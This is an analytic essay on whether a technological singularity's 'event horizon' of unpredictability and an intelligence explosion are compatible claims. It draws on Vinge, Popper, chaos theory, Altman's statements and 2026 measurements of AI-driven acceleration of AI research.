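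These routes may also have feedback loops. A surgeon with a brain implant might design a better implant, and a genetically engineered genius might become a geneticist and work on the next generation. In a post to the Extropians list in September 1998, Vinge agreed that amplification might develop slowly, but thought it might be explosive once it happened. The genetic loop would be slower, since engineered children take about 20 years to grow up and start that work. Neither loop is an intelligence explosion as defined here, because the explosion claims are about AI, but a fast loop would have much the same effects. The clearest case of a horizon without a runaway is an enhancement that works only once, such as a drug that makes everyone who takes it a genius but can't be improved.

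Enhancement also makes it less clear whose predictions the horizon limits. Vinge conceded in another post that people who became superhuman would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon that moves as they do, and that they "might take it in stride". Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, thought that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because people who get smarter also see further ahead. The horizon claims are about what humans can predict, so in a world of enhanced people, whether the claims are true could depend on whether those people still count as human.

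### Discoveries that nobody can make in advance

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, whether or not smarter minds exist. He was attacking theories such as Marx's, which claim to have found laws of historical development. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, examines Popper's own summary, which has five steps:

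1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is misguided.

Popper's reason for step 2 is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger naimisha_forest gives the internet as an example in *Can we predict the future course of history?* If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper also said he had a formal proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. If he was right, a superintelligence couldn't predict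 its own future results either.

The effects of antibiotics alone make step 1 easy to accept about the past. Applying it to the future assumes that a trend will continue, and Popper himself warned against relying on trends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some of his critics but argues that Popper's reasoning is itself based on a weak form of historicism.

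A standard objection to step 2 is that people can foresee a discovery in outline without being able to make it. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions this example but prefers a more direct objection, that step 2 is true only by definition if "future knowledge" means knowledge that we don't have yet. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This doesn't show that the exam has any such questions, and Popper's reasoning likewise doesn't show that anyone will discover anything unexpected. The article accepts that past experience makes unexpected discoveries extremely likely, but then step 2 is a forecast rather than a truth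 of logic.

Step 3 also needs a restriction, because new knowledge doesn't affect everything. Thomas Malthus expected population growth to cause mass starvation, and he was wrong partly because he could not foresee later advances in farming. But astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Popper accepted that his argument rules out prediction only where the growth of knowledge may affect events, and that economists can still predict what will happen under specified conditions.

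Popper's argument has nearly the same form as the Deep Blue argument. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves perfectly would play chess as well as Deep Blue, and anyone who could predict tomorrow's discovery perfectly would already know it. The predictor has neither that skill nor that knowledge, so both arguments rule out predicting the exact moves or discovery, but they allow predicting the result. A doctor in 1930 could have predicted that someone would find better treatments for infections without knowing what they would be.

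But the Deep Blue argument limits only the weaker of two minds, whereas Popper's limits everyone, because it is about what a mind or a society can predict of its own future. A superintelligence could foresee many human discoveries, having already made them, but not its own. The limit also has no starting date, since it applied just as much in 1500. It therefore can't be what Vinge had in mind, although it could make a horizon worse. If superior minds made discoveries ten times faster, much more of what matters in ten years would depend on things that nobody knows yet.

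### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast they grow for a ball bouncing among three round disks. The disks have radius *R* and form an equilateral triangle, with a gap of at least *L* between any two. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

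Suppose that the ball is heading for a point slightly to one side of a disk's center. If *b* is how far off center its path is, and *θ* is the angle between that path and a line from the point of impact to the center, then

*b* = *R* · sin *θ*.

Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance d*b* to the side. It hits the disk at an angle that differs by

d*θ* = d*b* / (*R* · cos *θ*).

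Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two directions now differ by 2 · d*θ*. After the balls cross the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*L* · d*θ* apart. Since cos *θ* is never more than 1, this distance is at least

(2*L*/*R*) · d*b*.

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so any uncertainty about the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it is about 244 million (5¹²) times as large. If we initially know the position to within the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m), the uncertainty is then 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so we can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

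Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimeter can predict about three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes this kind of growth in error as ignorance moving leftward through a written number, from the tenths place to the tens. If the ball's position were written in base 5, the error would move one place to the left with every bounce.

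A superintelligence could build better cameras, so it might predict the eighth bounce better than we can. But it couldn't predict past about 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anything can have both a position and a velocity. Measuring the ball's position more exactly would make its velocity less certain, so the prediction would still fail after a similar number of bounces.

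Chaos usually makes details unpredictable, but not averages. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, but historical averages still give useful odds. It argues that the same may be true of people. Chaotic activity among neurons can amplify small uncertainties in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. We can still often predict what our friends will do, partly because not everything in a brain is chaotic.

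A superintelligence could still be much better than us despite these limits. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that such arguments tend to prove too much, because chaos limits humans too, and it hasn't stopped us from getting far ahead of other animals. This is partly because a capable agent can often avoid chaos or correct for it. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. They score mostly from the parts of the table where they can predict the ball.

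Chaos therefore produces a very different horizon from Vinge's. It existed before any minds did, and it narrows the gap between better and worse forecasters, since after a dozen bounces a superintelligence can predict no better than a child. A superintelligence that avoided chaos as those players do might make parts of the world easier to predict.

### A horizon that has already arrived

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, thought that the future was already unpredictable to nearly everyone. People could make reasonable forecasts of population, sports results and oil prices, but he thought these no longer measured the progress of civilization. That progress depended on a complex mix of ideas, technologies and institutions. Nobody had an adequate model of this mix, and most people had never tried to understand how it was changing. "For most people, this Singularity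 point has already arrived," he wrote, and a future with more and smarter people and machines would look about as confusing to them as the present.

Chislenko preferred to speak of a "Concept Horizon" rather than a singularity, because the phrase implies an observer. Each person has their own horizon, and it keeps moving. An organization could have one too, and he thought large research groups might come to model the whole system better than anyone before them.

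Damien Sullivan went further in a post to the Extropians list entitled "been there, done that". He had heard people say that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. Companies can therefore produce things too complicated for any single mind to understand, and he suggested that in this sense the singularity had already happened. Language, money, writing and law had made it possible by letting large numbers of people cooperate.

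Chislenko is probably right about most people, but this is different from Vinge's horizon. Somebody understands each part of a 747, those people can talk to one another, and a patient outsider can learn any part. Boeing's engineers can also predict how the whole plane will fly. Nobody understands the world economy this well, but economists are no less intelligent than the people whose behavior they try to forecast.

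### Is this just ordinary uncertainty?

Chaos, Popper's argument and Chislenko's complexity show that the future can be unpredictable without an intelligence explosion. But the future has always been uncertain, and none of these three is a horizon in any interesting sense, because the horizon claims are about what happens once smarter-than-human minds exist. These cases are also a reason not to treat failed forecasts as a sign that such minds have arrived.

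Three features might make a horizon special: a sharp onset, a cause in superior minds, and no recovery through study.

| Case | Sharp onset | Caused by superior minds | Could study restore prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence without a runaway | Possibly | Yes | Partly, since the mind stays much the same |
| Linear takeover | Only in appearance | Yes | Partly, but the gap keeps growing |
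| Enhanced people | Probably not | Yes | Partly, and some people can join them |
| Future discoveries | No | No | Yes, once somebody makes the discovery |
| Chaos | No | No | Not for details, but often for averages |
| Social complexity | No | No | Partly, since experts understand the parts |

A sharp onset matters least, since by 1998 Vinge no longer made speed part of the definition. He did still require superior minds.

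Vinge preferred "singularity" to "horizon" mainly because "horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes, which the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb. Even a person from a few thousand years ago could probably learn to live in a modern city within a few years. Vinge expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, which no amount of study would overcome.

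Sullivan disagreed, for much the same reason as Hanson. He thought a superior mind would differ from ours only as a fast computer with a lot of memory differs from a slow one with little. If Sullivan and Hanson are right, people could in principle see past any horizon that superior minds create, given enough study, but that study might take longer than those minds stay the same. An explosion isn't needed to create a horizon, but it could keep people from ever seeing past one by shortening the time available for study.

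## Can someone consistently hold both claims?

Neither claim entails the other, but plenty of people, including Vinge in 1993, have believed both. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted singularity talk into three schools and wrote that their core claims "support each other" while their strong claims "tend to contradict each other". His only example of a contradiction is someone who extrapolates Moore's law to make predictions about 2099. That person tries to outguess superhuman minds, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out, and assumes that progress will keep its present pace, which the strong Intelligence Explosion claim denies. The example shows how Accelerating Change conflicts with the other two schools, but Yudkowsky doesn't explain why those two might conflict with each other.

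### Predicting across the horizon

The strong explosion claim is that improvement will continue after the first smarter-than-human mind until capability is far above ours. This is a useful forecast about the period after that mind exists. A student choosing a forty-year career, for example, would want to know it. The strong horizon claim is that nobody can make a useful forecast about that period. Anyone who asserts both claims is therefore making a forecast that they also say nobody can make.

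Both claims could be true. The horizon claim is about what people can foresee, and an explosion could happen without anyone having had a good reason to expect it. But nobody could have good reasons to believe both claims, because good evidence for an explosion would let people make a useful forecast, which would be evidence against the strong horizon claim. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. "There will be an explosion, and nobody can predict anything useful about what follows" is roughly this kind of sentence.

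Weaker versions of the claims avoid the problem. The weak explosion claim can be true entirely because of events before smarter-than-human minds arrive, so it need not involve any forecast across the horizon. The weak horizon claim allows some useful forecasts, which could include the forecast of an explosion.

### Two ways to repair the conflict

Someone who wants to keep both strong claims could say that the horizon begins later. Suppose the first smarter-than-human mind arrives in 2030 and the explosion produces a superintelligence in 2035. If the horizon begins in 2035, the five years of predicted growth come before it.

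Moving the horizon to 2035 loses the main argument for it. The Deep Blue argument applies as soon as any mind is better than ours, and the difficulty of prediction grows gradually as the gap widens, so the argument gives no reason to pick 2035. The move also doesn't fully work, because someone who expects a superintelligence in 2035 presumably expects machines far more capable than people in 2036, barring a disaster. That is a useful forecast about what lies past the new horizon, and moving the date again would not avoid the problem.

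The other way to reconcile the claims is to limit the horizon to actions and values, and allow forecasts of capability. A forecaster might estimate how capable machines will be without knowing what they will want or do. Vinge did something like this in a post to the Extropians list in September 1998. He ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely scenario, and ranked second a scenario in which no singularity happens because people never learn to manage complex software. But he insisted that his idea left the form of the post-human world completely open.

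This repair removes the contradiction by giving up the strong horizon claim, because forecasts of capability alone can be very useful. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman expects AI models to find serious flaws in current encryption soon. A bank can act on that forecast by changing its encryption, without knowing whether any machine will try to read its records.

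Capability also can't be separated from values as neatly as the repair requires. The loop continues only if whoever controls the next step wants to take it. Max More pointed out in 1998 that very fast machine thinkers might find other pursuits just as interesting as raising intelligence. If people could predict nothing about the values of smarter-than-human machines, they couldn't predict that those machines would keep improving themselves. A forecaster therefore needs at least one belief about values, for example that companies will keep control of their machines and will want better ones than their rivals. That belief is plausible, but this version of the horizon was supposed to rule out forecasts about motives.

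The consistent position combines the strong explosion claim with the weak horizon claim. Someone who holds it expects machines to become far more capable than people, and expects forecasts of what those machines do to be much worse than today's forecasts of human affairs.

### Support without implication

Yudkowsky also says that the core claims support each other. This follows partly from how he worded them. The Event Horizon school's core claim includes the arrival of smarter minds, which is the condition for the Intelligence Explosion school's feedback loop. The loop would then produce even smarter minds, which would presumably make the future weirder.

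A small calculation shows how an explosion and a horizon could support each other without either implying the other. Suppose that smarter-than-human minds do arrive, and let *E* be a self-sustaining explosion and *H* a horizon in the weak sense. Suppose also that an explosion has probability 0.4, and that a horizon has probability 0.7 if there is an explosion and 0.3 if there isn't. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Then

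P(*H*) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46,

P(*E* given *H*) = (0.4 × 0.7) / 0.46 ≈ 0.61.

It may be easier to picture 100 possible futures:

| | Horizon | No horizon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| No explosion | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

Someone who learns that there is a horizon can ignore the 54 futures without one. Of the remaining 46, 28 contain an explosion, so the probability of an explosion rises from 0.40 to about 0.61. Someone who learns of an explosion instead should raise the probability of a horizon from 0.46 to 0.70. If an explosion implied a horizon, the table would have 0 futures with an explosion but no horizon, instead of 12, and if a horizon implied an explosion, it would have 0 with a horizon but no explosion, instead of 18.

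People disagree a lot about the first input, the starting probability of an explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. The example has no deadline, so their figures aren't estimates of the same thing, but they can illustrate the effect of different starting points. With 0.2 in place of 0.4, learning of a horizon raises the probability of an explosion to about 0.37. With 0.5, it raises it to 0.70. Two people who started from these probabilities would both become more confident, but they would still disagree about as much as before.

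Whether learning of a horizon raises or lowers the probability of an explosion depends on the other two inputs. There are decent reasons to think a horizon is more likely with an explosion than without one, since an explosion would widen the gap between machines and people and leave less time to study each new machine. But Bostrom's track hypothesis suggests the opposite for very long-range questions, because an explosion might lock in a value that people know. If we swap the 0.7 and the 0.3, learning of a horizon lowers the probability of an explosion from 0.40 to about 0.22. Whether the two claims support each other is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may be different for predictions about next year than for predictions about the next million years.

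### Altman's lit path

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Sam Altman appears to predict what lies beyond the event horizon. He wrote in the first line that we are past it, and then made a series of forecasts. He thought that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He also listed some things that would stay the same, such as people loving their families and swimming in lakes.

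Klainerman's reading of "event horizon" as a point of no return fits Altman's essay much better than the strong horizon claim, which would make these forecasts senseless. Altman never repeats the phrase or connects it with prediction. Near the end, he writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit" and that the dark areas are receding fast, which is almost the opposite of Vinge's opaque wall. Fortune (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

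Altman makes only the weak explosion claim. He writes that existing tools will help people build better AI, and he calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", distinct from an AI updating its own code autonomously. But his account of growth comes from the Accelerating Change school, since he describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In 2007, Yudkowsky complained about people who mash the three schools into "Singularity paste", and Altman's essay is a good example.

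The essay does make a modest version of the event horizon claim. Altman finds it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, and suggests they might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next. He is confident about the pace of discovery but not about what the discoveries will be. This makes the essay consistent, in much the same way as the repair that exempts capability.

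Altman's forecast for 2026 was right, as the Unique Games proof showed that October. But it wasn't a successful prediction of events beyond Vinge's horizon, which begins when smarter-than-human minds exist. In June 2025, Altman wrote only that humanity was close to building superintelligence.

### In the singularity, or on the eve of it

Altman's later remarks are harder to put in order. In July 2026, he told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December, he said on *The a16z Show* that "we are on the eve of the singularity", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. The December remark would fit his 2025 claim that we are past the event horizon, because someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon before reaching the singularity. But it doesn't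 fit his July remark, five months earlier, that we were already in the singularity.

Journalists explained the singularity in different ways. ABC News described it as a threshold where AI can improve itself, which is about the intelligence explosion, while Stanciuc described it as the point where AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow, which is about the event horizon.

Elon Musk went further than Altman in November 2026. Alex Mark (2026), in *Elon Musk*, quotes a post by Musk that reads, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Less than three months earlier, Musk had predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Either that forecast came true more than a year early, or Musk's "super intelligence" doesn't have to be superhuman at everything digital. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk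 is on a prediction rampage*, points out that Musk had predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus thinks Musk simply moved the date. The two predictions aren't quite the same, but both say what AI will be able to do by a certain date, and the strong horizon claim would rule out such forecasts once smarter-than-human minds exist.

In the December interview, Altman came closer to describing a real event horizon. He expected AI models to make possible things that nobody could invent before, perhaps including space elevators or nanobots. Their order would "probably be very unpredictable", he said, but "the trend seems certain". 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the conversation, also reports him as saying that history is no longer a reliable reference. That doesn't fit well with his remark about the trend, because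 expecting a trend to continue means relying on history.

Altman also told the interviewers that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, but he predicted that people 20 or 30 years from now won't believe how bad life is today. These statements can be consistent because the destination can be easier to predict than the route, as in Yudkowsky's drive to the airport. But Altman said that his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high", so his long-range forecast seems to depend on people avoiding that danger.

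### Whether there is any point in planning

Bostrom's main objection to unpredictability in 1998 was about what people should do. The strong form of the claim is that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, not just unavailable so far. Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate how any present action would affect it. For example, someone who knows that a safety program would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% knows something useful about what follows the singularity. If the strong horizon claim is true, nobody can know even that much, so nobody has a reason to fund the program.

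This doesn't show that the strong horizon claim is false, since the truth may be discouraging. The claim removes the reason to try to steer what happens after the horizon, but it could still support delay. If the years before the horizon are good and fairly predictable, delay adds more of them, and by hypothesis nobody can tell whether it makes what comes afterward better or worse.

In practice, few people should be certain enough of the claim to stop planning. Suppose someone is 90% sure of it and thinks that, if it is false, good preparation would raise the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points. Preparation would then raise the overall chance by half a percentage point, which is a lot if humanity's survival is at stake.

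In the same discussion, Robin Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept many smart people from thinking seriously past a certain point. He quoted Sandberg's comparison with religious believers who end an inquiry by calling something the will of God. He said that many of Vinge's fans even rebuked others for trying to analyze what would happen, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Hanson himself saw no sharp horizon, only a view that fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", which would leave researchers some reason to keep trying to see further.

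Vinge defended speculation as vital if the takeoff was slow. In that case, people would live alongside the early superhumans for years and could correct their guesses as they went. A takeoff of a few hours would leave no time to learn or respond. But everything would then depend on what people had done beforehand, so their earlier guesses would matter even more, provided those guesses were better than chance.

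One of Vinge's scenarios shows how speculation can be useful in either case. He imagined two countries with military programs to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever finishes first will win for good. As each side spies on the other, the race shrinks to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this might be "a real extinction event". We can see the danger without knowing what a superhuman mind would do, because the people taking the risks are ordinary humans acting before the horizon. Erdil and Kokotajlo reached a similar practical conclusion in 2026, despite their different probabilities. According to Patel, they agreed that civilization needs a plan that makes sense at either 20% or 50%, and the advice from the conversation was to stop antagonizing China if a global treaty will be necessary.

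Altman now treats the horizon as something people can choose not to cross. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, he and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they also want safeguards in place before each step up. A week later, Altman said he wanted the limit so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future", as Sanders quotes him. He didn't think the limit had to last forever, because he expected people to get smarter too.

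Altman's reasoning assumes a gradual form of the weak horizon claim, in which prediction gets worse as the gap between machines and people widens. His reasoning would make little sense under the strong claim, because prediction would fail at the first smarter-than-human mind, and a limit above that level would come too late to prevent that.

He also said that people will need limits on "how fast and how far" self-improvement goes. A speed limit would slow an explosion and give people more time to study each generation of machines, but a slow loop could eventually open the same gap as a fast one. A limit on the gap would apply even to a machine that people had built without any loop. To enforce it, regulators would have to predict accurately, before each training run, how capable the new model will be, which is the one kind of forecast that even a believer in the explosion needs.

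## How can the intelligence explosion claim be tested?

Forecasts of how capable AI will become depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, and by the end of 2026 several groups had tried to measure that speedup.

According to the weak explosion claim, AI is improving faster than it would if researchers had the same budgets and chips but no help from AI. Testers have to estimate the rate of progress without AI help, because nobody can observe it. According to the strong claim, once AI does nearly all the research, advances in AI will lead to further advances with no extra human effort, and this will continue even when machines are far better than any person. In the simplest model, each doubling of capability would then arrive sooner than the last. If AI took over the research and each doubling took longer than the one before, that would count heavily against the strong claim.

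### Returns to research effort

The strong claim depends mainly on the returns to research effort, which is the number of times AI capability or efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. This is the *r* that determined the exponent in the growth equation. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes capability four times as large.

To see why 1 is the dividing line, suppose that AIs do all the research, and that a more capable AI does proportionally more of it per year. The first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months. The second requires twice as much new research. If *r* is 1, the AIs are now twice as capable, so they need 12 months again. If *r* is 1.2, they are about 2.3 times as capable and need only 10.4 months, then 9.1 for the doubling after that. If *r* is 0.8, they need 13.8 months and then 15.8. (This treats the AIs as unchanging within each round. Letting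 them improve continuously would shorten all these times but leave the dividing line at 1.)

In this model, *r* is also the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. An AI that is 1% more capable does 1% more research every year from then on. Cumulative research is eventually about 1% higher than it would otherwise have been, and capability is about *r*% higher. So the strong explosion claim is true only if *r* stays above 1 until machines are far more capable than humans.

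Davidson and colleagues report that the research group Epoch AI found returns of 0.8 to 3.5 in several areas of AI. Their own central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). This estimate counts only cognitive work as an input and allows for kinds of progress besides efficiency. The second doubling in the example would take 18 months at the bottom of that range and two months at the top.

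Eth and Davidson argued that automating AI research could set off an explosion through software alone. Building on their paper, Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year. Even three years' worth of progress might leave machines well short of what the strong claim predicts.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* found suggestive but highly uncertain evidence for increasing returns, and argued that existing claims rest on weak data and misspecified models. One reader doubted that better estimates of returns were the right goal, and wanted researchers to study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as the amount of data AI needs to learn a new skill.

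### Software, chips and factories

Even a precise value of *r* for software would not settle the strong claim, because AI might also increase the supply of chips. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explosion by what AI has to improve. A software explosion requires only better software, an AI-technology explosion also requires better chips, and a full-stack explosion also requires AI and robots to build more chips.

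They expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the data for automating it themselves. Chip design relies more on specialized knowledge that people pass from master to apprentice, mostly outside AI companies. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

The returns look higher for chip design than for software. Historically, doubling all research on computing hardware has led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. The figure would be lower if only the thinking doubled, without more laboratories, and it should fall as chips approach physical limits. In factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so returns start at about 1. They rise above 1 if the robots also help to design better robots, and could fall below 1 if raw materials get harder to extract. Davidson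 and colleagues estimate a chance of about 65% that the chip design loop could sustain acceleration by itself, and about 80% for the chip production loop.

This makes the strong claim difficult to refute. If software progress leveled off in 2028, the claim could still come true in the 2040s through new factories. The kinds of explosion would also leave different evidence. A software explosion could happen in a few companies' data centers within months, and outsiders might learn of it only when somebody released a product. A full-stack explosion would require construction that nobody could hide.

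Acceleration is also different from a single jump in speed. Suppose AI replaces human researchers and progress becomes ten times faster, then gradually slows because *r* is 0.8. The weak claim would be true and the strong claim false, although Davidson and colleagues would be willing to call this an intelligence explosion too.

### Would a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as ideas to test. In a software explosion the number of AI researchers grows much faster than the number of chips, so they might end up waiting in line. How much this would slow them depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Economists often model such cases with the formula

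*R* = (½ · *L*^*ρ* + ½ · *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *R* is effective research effort, *L* is research labor, *C* is computing power for experiments, and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace the other. They usually quote the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If labor and computing both start at 1 and only labor grows, research effort rises to these levels:

| *σ* | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
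|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes √(*L* · *C*). The equal weights are only for illustration. If *σ* is 0.5, even infinitely many brilliant researchers would at most double the research effort, and a software explosion would stall almost at once. If *σ* is 0.8, there is still a cap, but progress could get a lot faster before reaching it. If *σ* is 1, a shortage of chips weakens the loop but never caps it.

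People who expect an explosion reply that *C* would effectively grow, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. If training a model of a given ability takes a tenth of the computation it used to, a company can run ten times as many experiments on models of that ability. This reply is good for small experiments but weaker if some methods that succeed on small models fail on the largest, because the largest training runs use as many chips as a company can spare, however efficient its algorithms are.

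AI could also get more out of scarce chips by choosing better experiments. A company that needs half the computing power to reach the same finding has, in effect, doubled its chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an accidental experiment on the shortage of chips. In August 2026, new security rules restricted where OpenAI's researchers could run Astra, the company's most advanced model. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Teams evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, as you would expect if chips were holding research back. But those experiments may have been less useful than the ones they replaced.

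People who disagree about this bottleneck can interpret the same facts very differently. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed among its staff, or roughly a 40-fold gain. In response, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labor, doubling that speed would speed up progress by about 14% on Anthropic's figure and 35% on Redwood's.

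### How much of the research does AI do?

AI can start a self-improvement loop only if it does AI research, so companies have begun to report how much of that research it does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced one such index in September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks in each category. A separate Claude model then rated the AI's part on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working entirely on its own).

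By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it entirely on its own.

The rise is impressive but hard to interpret. One version of Claude judged the work of others, which is an obvious weakness. The index also counts tasks when they cross a line between levels, so a fairly small improvement could move many across within a few months. And the share of the work that AI leads doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress. If the 26% is the easiest quarter of the work, handing it over saves people time but leaves them with all the slow parts.

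In OpenAI's research organization, the total time worked by coding agents first exceeded human time in June 2026, and by mid-August the organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had far more computing power.

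In November, OpenAI estimated in a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts the 79% success rate for monitoring training runs with the 25% rate for code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen also quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

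This unevenness limits the overall gain. If AI makes three quarters of a project instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the project gets only four times faster. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the next bottleneck.

These reports are good evidence that AI does a growing amount of real research, which the weak claim requires. They are much weaker evidence for the strong claim because they measure how much research AI does, while *r* depends on how much progress the research produces. If AI did 100% of the research but *r* was 0.5, progress would get one large boost and then slow down. Or *r* could be 2 for software without causing runaway growth yet, because people were still doing the half of the work that delayed the rest.

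### Is AI progress getting faster?

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability, including a straight line and a curve that rises to infinity, and checked which best predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People came up with that technique, so this kind of acceleration can happen with very little feedback from AI.

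METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to separate AI's contribution from everything else. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

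The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI help accounted for about 80% of it. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI made it progress about 1.6 times as fast as it otherwise would have. This supports the weak claim more directly than any count of tasks does. But the 80% is METR's judgment, and few others can check it because Anthropic redacted most of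 the evidence METR found most informative.

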